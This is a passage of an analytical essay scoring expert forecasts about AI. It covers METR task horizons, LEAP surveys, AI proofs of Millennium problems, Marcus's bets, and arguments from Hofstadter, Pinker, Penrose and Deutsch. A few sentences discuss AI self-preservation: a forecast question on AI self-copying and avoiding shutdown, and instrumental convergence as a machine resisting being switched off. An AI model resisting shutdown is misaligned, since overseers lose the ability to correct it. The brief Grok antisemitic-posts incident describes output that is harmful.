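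The panel's forecasts in spring 2026 look similar. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks, in human expert time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

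Superforecasters now expect faster progress than the specialists on at least one measure. The median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. They were further off than experts in 2022, but they seem to have adjusted faster. This counts in their favour, because a reader in late 2026 needs forecasters who respond to evidence more than ones who happened to start near the right answer.

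LEAP defines general AI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100, and 2050 as the middle date if it does. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. If the experts are right, the 2016 survey's much-mocked forecast of 2061 may prove closer than Legg's 2028.

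### The Millennium Prize question

In its second survey, in 2025, LEAP asked its panel whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem", a forecast that could be checked much sooner than most of the panel expected. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven such problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each, and by mid-2025 mathematicians had solved one. The median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving or helping to solve another by 2030, and 60% by 2040.

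On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The solution shows that they can. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes it as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. A group of AI agents produced the proof, and OpenAI checked it with Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

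Under LEAP's rules, the question resolves "Yes" if CMI credibly reports that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably indispensable. The Navier–Stokes proof seems to meet the first condition, because AI agents produced it.

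A dispute over credit slightly complicates the Navier–Stokes case. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working together on related problems. It says Buckmaster accused OpenAI of improper conduct and hurriedly published their results. If people were already close to a solution, mathematicians could doubt whether the AI was indispensable, but that would matter only if LEAP's organisers sent the case to the panel.

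The prize itself will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's (CMI) *Millennium Prize Rules* require general acceptance among mathematicians and at least two years after publication in an approved outlet. A proof published in 2027 could not win before 2029. LEAP requires only a credible report from CMI, not a prize, so a formal "Yes" could come sooner. In substance, the event in the question has already happened, and scoring it that way gives these results.

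| Deadline | Cautious quarter of experts (at most) | Median expert | Confident quarter (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10%, Brier score 0.81 | 20%, score 0.64 | 50%, score 0.25 |
| 2040 | 30%, score 0.49 | 60%, score 0.16 | 81%, score 0.04 |

The scores understate how surprised the median expert should be. If the 20% chance had been spread evenly over the five and a half years to the end of 2030, the chance of the event happening before September 2026 would have been only about 4%. Most forecasters would have given the first year less than an even share, because they expected AI to improve. This is only one question, and events with a 4% chance do happen. But the result fits with the Olympiad, the Putnam and the programming test, where experts also expected AI to take much longer than it did.

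Other forecasters were not much better. In late 2025, the crowd on isinlor's Metaculus question *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020) gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next of the problems to be solved. Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is stricter. It requires AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could stay open for some time after the mathematics is finished. Its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035 and gave about a 26% chance that it would happen before 2030.

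Leaders of AI companies predicted much faster progress than the LEAP experts did. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That forecast fits an AI solution to a Millennium problem in 2026 better than the panel's 20% does. But LEAP's experts had reasons to discount what these leaders said. One called Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months "a fantastic dud", and another noted how long Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars. Both criticisms were about timing, and the leaders could be wrong about most dates but still right about the general direction.

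### Short-run accuracy and views on risk

The tournament's organisers hoped to let readers identify the people who have forecast AI best and adopt their view of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. They asked the same people about the next few years and about the year 2100, then compared accuracy on the resolved questions with beliefs about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

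Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely, which a difference in accuracy might have explained. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, said the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%.

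The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Everyone in the tournament was fairly good at forecasting, and the effect of a skill is hard to detect among people who have similar amounts of it. The accuracy score also covered all 38 questions, including some unrelated to AI, such as the price of hydrogen. On the AI questions alone, the group that was more worried about extinction made smaller errors. This gives only slight support to the worried side, because the two groups differ in many other ways and the comparison rests on four related outcomes.

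An earlier project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Its organisers asked them which events before 2030 would change their minds, and by how much. The concerned and sceptical groups began about 25 percentage points apart on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that learning the answer to the best single question would narrow that gap by about one point on average.

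One question shows why the expected change was so small. It was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that a "yes" would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave a "yes" only a 1% chance, so the average rise they expected from it was 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.009 percentage points.

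The two groups also largely agreed about capability. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant areas. Their estimates of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years, a category broader than extinction, were fairly close too, at 30% and 40%. They differed mainly on how soon the harm would come, and the participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject without settling it. Because the groups agreed about what AI will be able to do but differed two-hundredfold on the danger this century, we can't use a good score on capability forecasts to decide which group to believe about the danger.

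The people in the tournament who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation: participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely when no outcome would be known in time to prove them wrong. This may be part of the explanation, but someone who sincerely believes that AI is safe while it is weak and dangerous once it is strong would make the same pattern of forecasts. Sceptics can also give very low probabilities for 2100 without fear of correction.

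More of the tournament's questions fall due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, both groups will again score badly, and the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.98 will be slightly worse than the experts' 0.83. If he doesn't, both scores will be below 0.01, too close to distinguish the groups on that question.

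## Cognitive scientists on neural networks

None of the forecasting studies reports a separate score for cognitive scientists. But cognitive scientists published arguments about neural networks for decades before chatbots arrived, and we can now check some of those claims.

### Two camps

In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus describes a nearly 70-year dispute over how to build AI. One side wanted machines that combine symbols by rules, much as algebra does, and the other wanted networks loosely modelled on the brain. Psychologists had the same dispute about how the human mind works.

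The connectionists held that a network could learn language and thought from examples. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network on English verbs and their past tenses. They gave it no rule about "-ed", yet it learned to add the ending to many verbs it had not seen. For a while it also added "-ed" to irregular verbs, as children do. Four years later Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences. It learned to treat nouns and verbs differently, although the data did not label them. Companies train today's language models on the same task, with far more text.

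Their opponents thought that people need symbols and some inborn mental structure. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that nothing in the design of a network guarantees this. The same year Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized the past-tense network in detail, noting that it had produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail", a kind of mistake that children rarely if ever make.

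In 1997, Gary Marcus, who studied under Pinker, trained networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones, so they never saw an answer that ended in 1. When he gave them 15 (1111), they returned 14 (1110). They could copy some even numbers they had not seen, but no odd ones. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) treats many later weaknesses of neural networks as versions of this failure to go beyond the training examples.

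Readers could not have used reputation to choose between the camps. Fodor and Pinker were at least as well known as Rumelhart and Elman, and all four had spent years on the disputed question. The connectionists' general approach has done much better on language, but their own networks had the faults their critics described.

Rumelhart, McClelland and Elman built networks themselves, so they count as AI researchers on the networks of their day. Marcus experimented on early networks and later ran a start-up that used deep learning (the training of networks with many layers). He has not done research on building large language models, so on those he is an adjacent-field expert. According to Marcus's essay *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, said that year that someone who did not develop algorithms had no right to criticise them.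 This objection is weak against a claim that a system fails at some task, because anyone can test the system, but it is stronger against a claim about what the next algorithm will be able to do.

### Marcus's list of limits

In November 2012 Marcus wrote in The New Yorker that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He said it lacked ways of representing causes, would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling", had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences", and was a long way from using everyday knowledge about objects. The 2018 paper included all four criticisms in a list of ten.

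| Limit, in Marcus's words (2018) | Position in late 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| "data hungry" | A chatbot can use an invented word after reading one definition, but training takes vastly more text than a child hears | Partly |
| "shallow and has limited capacity for transfer" | One model can translate, program and sit exams, but small changes to a familiar puzzle can still trip it up | Partly |
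| "no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure" | Models write long programs full of parts nested inside other parts | No, in practice |
| "struggled with open-ended inference" | Models answer questions that depend on facts missing from the text, with some errors | Mostly no |
| "not sufficiently transparent" | Researchers can explain some of what happens inside a model, but far from all of it | Yes |
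| "not been well integrated with prior knowledge" | Models pick up everyday facts and textbook physics from their training text | No |
| "cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation" | Models explain the difference well, and researchers disagree about what lies behind the explanation | Cannot be scored, because of "inherently" |
| "presumes a largely stable world" | Models know little about events after their training unless they can look them up | Partly |
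| "answers often cannot be fully trusted" | Models still invent facts | Yes |
| "difficult to engineer with" | Companies sell many products built on models, but cannot guarantee how they will behave in new situations | Mostly yes |

The limits that neural networks have overcome were mostly about what they could do, while those that remain mostly concern how reliably they do it. Of the four gaps on the 2012 list, three have largely closed, and the fourth, on causes, can't be scored.

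Scoring the list this way is a little unfair to Marcus. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they describe the field as of January 2018, and he had good evidence for them. In one experiment he cites, 16 systems answered questions about passages of text, and their average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when researchers added an irrelevant sentence to each passage.

His forecasts elsewhere in the paper did worse. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". The claim was doubly hedged and had no date, but anyone who acted on it in 2018 would have missed most of the progress that followed. He also thought common-sense questions needed "entirely different sorts of tools". One example was whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, which any current chatbot can answer.

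Marcus's clearest misjudgment was about a method already in use. Some researchers were training networks to predict the next frame of a film, which needs no human labels. He thought the approach useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Two years later, GPT-3 was trained on the same principle, by predicting the next word of a text.

### What human-like learning would need

Other cognitive scientists made claims that sound similar but are harder to refute. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2016) argued that such machines would need to build causal models, have something like an infant's grasp of objects and other minds, and be able to make new ideas out of old parts. In one of the paper's examples, a well-known network that had practised the Atari game Frostbite for about 924 hours still played far worse than a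 person who had practised for two hours.

The point about practice was right at the time, but engineers soon reduced the gap. By 2021 a system called EfficientZero had a better median score than people across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. On the point about old parts, Lake and Marco Baroni found in 2017 that networks failed badly when they had to combine familiar words in new ways, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint. In 2023 they trained a standard type of network to match people on tests of this kind by giving it practice on a long series of small combination puzzles.

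Lake and his colleagues described what a machine would need in order to learn as people do. They did not say when anything would happen, so there is no forecast to score. Readers can easily mistake their description for a claim about what machines will be able to do without learning that way, but language models have passed many exams without learning as people do.

### Hofstadter's reversal

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. In January 2018 he published an essay in The Atlantic on the shallowness of Google Translate. ArtsJournal's *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018) gives his reasons for testing it. He partly feared that machines were about to replace translators and partly hoped to reassure himself that they were not, and he had long thought it important to combat exaggerated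 claims about AI.

In one of his tests, Hofstadter described a couple who own two of everything, including his car and her car, and his towels and her towels. The French words for "his" and "her" depend on the thing owned, not the owner, so a good translator has to add something to show whose car is whose. Google Translate wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses that distinction. Hofstadter thought machines might someday translate jokes, novels and poems superbly, but only when they were "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are".

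That week the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit (2018), in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI*, accepted much of Hofstadter's criticism of Google Translate but rejected his prediction. Shallit pointed out that he could translate a passage about war without having been in one. If machines could already produce mediocre translations without human experience, he saw no good reason they would need it for excellent ones. He compared Hofstadter's view to saying that an aircraft can't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Shallit was far less famous than Hofstadter, and his guess has held up better, although neither gave a date.

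In 2023 Hofstadter said publicly that his beliefs about AI were collapsing. In *Doug Hofstadter*, an interview with Kim, he said he had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Now he was torn between thinking they might eclipse people in five years, thinking it might take twenty, and having no idea. He was especially surprised that anything deep could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

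Hofstadter's 2018 prediction is still hard to mark as wrong. It seems to have failed, because language models usually get sentences like the one about the cars right without ever having owned a car. But he now reasons that if a system's words track the world consistently, they have meaning, and that meaning implies ideas and some degree of thought. On that view, the machines have partly met his condition. Because the prediction can be read either way, it gave readers very little guidance.

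The reversal was also less sudden than it looked. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* notes that Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, while his public criticisms of language models were widely circulated and trusted. People who deferred to those criticisms were therefore relying on only part of his view.

He did not withdraw the criticism. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as perfectly reliable authorities. His view of the machines' flaws had changed much less than his view of how long they would stay behind people.

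### Marcus's tests and bets

Unlike Hofstadter, Marcus has put dates on his predictions. In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected general AI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus defined general AI as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and proposed five tests for it. He offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would not pass three of them by 2029. Others raised the pot to $500,000, and a week later Musk had not replied. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to pass all three.

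At the end of 2024 Marcus did find an opponent, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks in their bet. Brundage wins if judges they both accept decide that AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Four come from the 2022 list. Marcus and Brundage dropped that list's fifth task, cooking, to keep robotics out of the bet.

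If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Brundage breaks even if his probability of winning, p, satisfies 2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), which gives about 91%. The terms therefore suggest that Brundage was at least that confident, but they are almost no evidence of Marcus's confidence, because he would gain from the bet if Brundage's chance of winning were anything below 91%. Both also promised to donate their own sums whatever happened, so only the choice of charity depends on the result. Early in 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

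After a year, Jessica Taylor judged in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI could perhaps do the reading task but could not do four of the ten tasks. *Hurtling through 2026 (2026)* predicted, with only 80% confidence, that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old, which bears on the video game task. The judges will not rule until the bet ends, so the verdicts below are estimates.

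| Task | List | Evidence by late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including the jokes, and summarise it without inventing anything | Both | Models can process video, but inventing nothing is a high bar | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Both | Perhaps possible by the end of 2025 | Probably met |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts | Bet | Fluent writing, but models still invent facts | Not reliably |
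| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Bet | Playing one game as well as a child was still in doubt early in 2026 | Not shown |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Bet | Courts have caught lawyers filing invented cases since 2023 | Not reliably |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Both | Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, though not perfectly | Long enough, but not bug-free |
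| Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost unaided | Bet | No accepted example | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Bet | No accepted example | Not met |
| Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" almost unaided | Bet | Solutions to two Millennium problems | Disputed |
| Convert written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Both | AI has produced very large computer-checked proofs, but the bet's test is 20 papers out of 20 | Probably met |
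| Cook competently in any kitchen | 2022 only | No robot has shown this | Not met |

Marcus is more likely to lose on the 2022 tests than on the bet. AI has probably passed two of the five tests already, and he would lose if a single system passed those two and a third in the three years left. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would pass more than two before 2030, while favouring him to win the bet.

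Brundage has about a year left and needs AI to complete eight tasks. Even if it completes all seven tasks other than the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel ones, he still needs at least one of those three. A reader who commented on the announcement thought these three went well beyond general AI and that Marcus had got a good deal. The Nobel task, a scientific discovery, looks the most likely of the three, so the judges' view of this year's mathematics is very important.

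On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians who maintain Lean, the proof-checking language, soon verified the proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

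Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but cautions against reading too much into it. Alpöge guided the work for months, which matters for a bet whose task allows "little or no human involvement". The work also relied on Lean and its library of over two million lines of human-written mathematics. No such library exists for medicine or business. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which led to little outside chess.

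The objection about human help is weaker for the Navier–Stokes problem, because a group of AI agents produced that proof. Brundage would still have to persuade the judges that a proof is a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people understanding, and they think these proofs don't. The bet doesn't mention understanding, but the term "paradigm-shifting" may allow the judges to consider it.

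Lean's role also complicates the old dispute. Lean is a symbolic system, and Marcus had recommended combining such systems with neural networks, so he can fairly say that the combination worked. But he expected the networks to handle perception and the symbols to handle inference, whereas here a neural network did much of the inference and Lean checked it. He was more open-minded the month before, after OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) says the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever trick that works only where a computer can check the answers, and that OpenAI had published too little to tell.

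### Who marks the yearly predictions

Marcus also publishes short-term predictions and grades them himself. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judges his seven predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3 model. He admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors", who had put more money into OpenAI than he expected. A critic who scored the same seven predictions at his request gave him 3.25.

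Most of the difference comes from the wording. Marcus had predicted "7-10 GPT-4 level models", and the critic counted more than 20. He had also predicted "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". No GPT-5 appeared in 2024, but OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, which the critic considered a massive advance. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as his yardstick when practically everyone expected it soon. He has a point, since a prediction market had put the chance of GPT-5 appearing that year at 76%. But he also predicted "no massive advance", so the absence of GPT-5 isn't enough to make the prediction correct.

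In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. If high confidence meant 95%, he would be well calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.06. But many of the predictions were safe, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and anyone who agreed with him would have scored just as well.

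Marcus's most distinctive predictions contradicted famous people. Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and he was right. Taylor found that most of the 2025 predictions she scored had overestimated AI, though she notes that people who expect little to happen are less likely to make predictions worth collecting. A reader in early 2025 would have done well to trust Marcus over Musk about the next twelve months.

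### Finding a weakness and predicting how long it lasts

These critics' best defence is that they described real faults. Hofstadter told Kim about a "proof" in which ChatGPT claimed that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. Someone who took Marcus's warnings about trust seriously in 2023 would have checked the cases in a chatbot's legal brief before filing it. Chatbots still invent facts three years later, and this is a large part of why several of the tasks in his bet remain unmet.

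Within about three years of that false proof, a language model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hofstadter had noticed a real fault, but it did not indicate how good at mathematics these systems would soon become. Finding a fault and predicting how long it will last seem to be largely separate skills. Cognitive scientists are trained to find faults. They know what a task requires of a mind, and they are good at designing cases that show whether a child or a machine has learned a rule or something that merely resembles it, as Marcus did with his odd numbers. Predicting how long a fault will last also requires knowing how many people are trying to fix it, how much money they have, and whether anyone can get round it without fixing it.

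The age of the fault supports only moderate confidence that it will last. Suppose a forecaster in 2018 knew only that networks had generalized poorly beyond their training examples for about 20 years. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule of thumb, gives something that has lasted n years a probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) of lasting k more. With n = 20 and k = 8, that is 21/29, or about 72%. The forecaster should have allowed at least a 28% chance that the fault would be gone by 2026, and more after seeing how quickly investment was growing.

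Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) begins with Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists and points out that AI had not replaced a single one. That was correct, but deep learning did not hit a wall. Marcus says the title referred to simply making models larger, and that industry insiders admitted in late 2024 that this method was reaching its limits. Even if he was right about that, AI companies added other methods, such as longer reasoning, and progress continued. Many readers had taken his criticism of one technique as a forecast for the whole field.

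These few critics are famous partly because they were critics, so they may not be typical of cognitive scientists. Marcus's short-term record shows that knowing a system's faults helps with forecasts for the next year, when most of those faults will still be there. It seems to help much less with forecasts for the next ten years.

### Pinker on catastrophe

Nearly all of these predictions concern what AI can do. Steven Pinker also argued against fears of AI catastrophe in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), but most of that argument cannot be scored as right or wrong.

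Pinker's best-known argument is that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and does not include a desire to dominate anyone. He thinks people who fear otherwise are projecting human psychology onto machines. No outcome so far could count for or against this view. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with almost any goal may resist being switched off because it can't reach the goal otherwise. That machine would not need a desire for power, so Pinker's argument doesn't really answer the reply. His expertise in psychology supports his claim that people are projecting, but it doesn't settle how machines would behave.

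Pinker also argued that a machine could not think its way to unlimited power, because knowledge of the world comes from slow experiments. If so, AI should advance fastest in subjects that need no experiments. This year's results in mathematics fit that prediction well, though this is only a rough check. The results don't show how much the need for experiments would slow AI down in other subjects, or that a machine would need unlimited power to do great harm.

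His most testable argument is that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would not be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. This implies that AI companies will test their systems properly before releasing them. In July 2025, xAI had to delete antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok and change the chatbot's instructions. This is weak evidence against the argument, because releasing an offensive chatbot is very different from giving a superintelligence control of anything. A psychologist of language also has no particular authority on how companies behave under competition.

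## Physicists and theoretical computer scientists on general AI

Cognitive scientists study minds, whereas physicists who speak publicly about AI usually base their claims on a result in logic or physics that they think settles what machines can do, a danger that would follow if powerful machines arrived, or a measured trend. Only the claims based on trends can be scored in the usual way.

An expert's eminence doesn't help us judge the arguments from logic and physics, because eminent people have reached opposite conclusions, at least one of which is wrong. Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician who won a Nobel Prize for his work on black holes, argues that no computer can have human mathematical understanding. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, argues that the laws of physics guarantee that a computer can do whatever a brain does.

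### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a machine can check proofs in it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if such a system is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes how the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's work in 1961 to argue that the mind is not a computer. Penrose's version, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), is about whether computations ever stop.

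1. List all the computations that act on a number n, as C₁(n), C₂(n) and so on.
2. Suppose mathematicians use a procedure, A, to discover that some computations never stop. Given q and n, A stops only if C_q(n) never does. A is sound, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, though it may give none.
3. Give A the same number twice, as A(n, n). This computation depends on one number, so it is somewhere on the list. Call it C_k(n).
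4. Now let n = k. C_k(k) is the computation in which A tests whether C_k(k) stops. If it stopped, then by soundness it would never stop, which is a contradiction. So it never stops.
5. A therefore gives no answer about C_k(k), but anyone who knows that A is sound has just worked the answer out.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not rely on any procedure that they could know to be sound. His critics mostly accept this, but they reject his next step, that mathematicians do not rely on any computable procedure.

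The standard reply to Penrose is that a program could match human mathematicians and still be too complicated for anyone to know it was sound. Putnam (1995), in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, gives the example of a program as long as the New York telephone book. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers similarly argues that a system that captured our reasoning might be as complex as the brain, and that we have no reason to think we could tell whether it was consistent. Mathematicians also make mistakes. Penrose answers that they correct them on reflection, but Putnam points out that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to programs that can revise their conclusions.

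Putnam says that all experts in mathematical logic had long rejected Penrose's argument, and complains that this "counts for nothing in Penrose's eyes". Krajewski (2020) still rejects it in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, and says that Gödel himself did not think his theorems alone ruled out a mechanical mind. Penrose's eminence was a poor guide to whether he was right about mathematical logic, even though it is about as close to his field as a neighbouring field can be.

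It is also hard to say what observations Penrose expected. Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, quotes his claim that a robot's lack of consciousness "ought ultimately to reveal itself" under long enough questioning. Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, replies that Penrose could understand only a finite number of questions in his lifetime, so a computer could in principle store his answers to all of them. Elsewhere in his book, Penrose allows that a computer might produce the right mathematics by chance, though he calls the odds against it "absurdly enormous". His closest thing to a forecast is that machines without understanding will not reliably produce good mathematics. It has no deadline, and he sets no limit on how long the questioning might have to last.

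### Deutsch and the missing idea

Deutsch's 2012 Aeon essay "Creative Blocks" begins from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical system as closely as we like. Since the brain is a physical system, Deutsch concludes that general AI must be possible. The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes the essay, including his remark that universality was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s.

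He also wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He thought general AI was neither impossible nor imminent. He argued that the ability to create new explanations sets human brains apart, and that no existing programming technique could reproduce it. Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* summarises the essay as saying that researchers would first need a breakthrough in understanding how human thought works, and would need philosophers' help to get it.

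One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Creative blocks* replied that creativity must involve some kind of search, which past experience can make more efficient. If so, better learning and search might be enough to produce creativity. Evolution also produced creative brains without any theory of creativity, so engineers may not need one. Deutsch's argument that general AI is possible is much stronger than his argument that current methods can't produce it, because only the first follows from physics.

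In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch described chatbots, search engines and game players as unrelated to the original goal of general AI, implying that better versions of existing programs would not produce it. He said nobody was any better at programming general AI than Alan Turing would have been, but allowed that a single idea might be all that was missing. His claims are therefore consistent with general AI arriving in 2015 or in 2500.

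Deutsch's views on whether general AI is possible don't settle whether it would be dangerous either. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he wants general AI to be free to form its own conjectures. According to the editor's introduction, several other contributors to the same book would consider that freedom dangerous.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how closely the count of prime numbers follows a smooth curve. In August 2026 Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis. Three months later Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

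The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed within a day that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Five days after the release, an Anthropic team posted a version of about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this version also passed every check.

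None of this refutes Penrose's formal argument. A program that listed every possible Lean proof, shortest first, would eventually reach this one, and that was already true in principle in 1994. Gödel's theorem concerns statements that a system cannot prove at all, whereas the Riemann hypothesis follows from Lean's three standard axioms. Claude is also not a procedure known to be sound, since it makes mistakes, which Lean rejects.

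Gödel's limit also affected the checking. Two of the checkers come with a proof that they never accept a false proof, but that proof assumes set theory. Some assumption is necessary because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Human mathematicians make much the same assumption, and there is no sign that they have a special way of knowing it is true.

The result is much harder to reconcile with Penrose's claims about behaviour. Listing proofs one by one would take far too long, so somebody or something had to see which ideas were worth trying. Alpöge says he chose the approach by combining two ideas from a simpler setting, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". One step needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge thinks that suggestion alone will astonish other mathematicians. Either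 Claude has some mathematical understanding, or mathematics at this level requires less understanding than Penrose thought.

Someone defending Penrose could say that Alpöge supplied the understanding. This defense works fairly well for the choice of approach, but less well for the later steps, because Alpöge admits to not being an expert in some of the mathematics used there. It doesn't work at all for the AI agents' Navier–Stokes proof.

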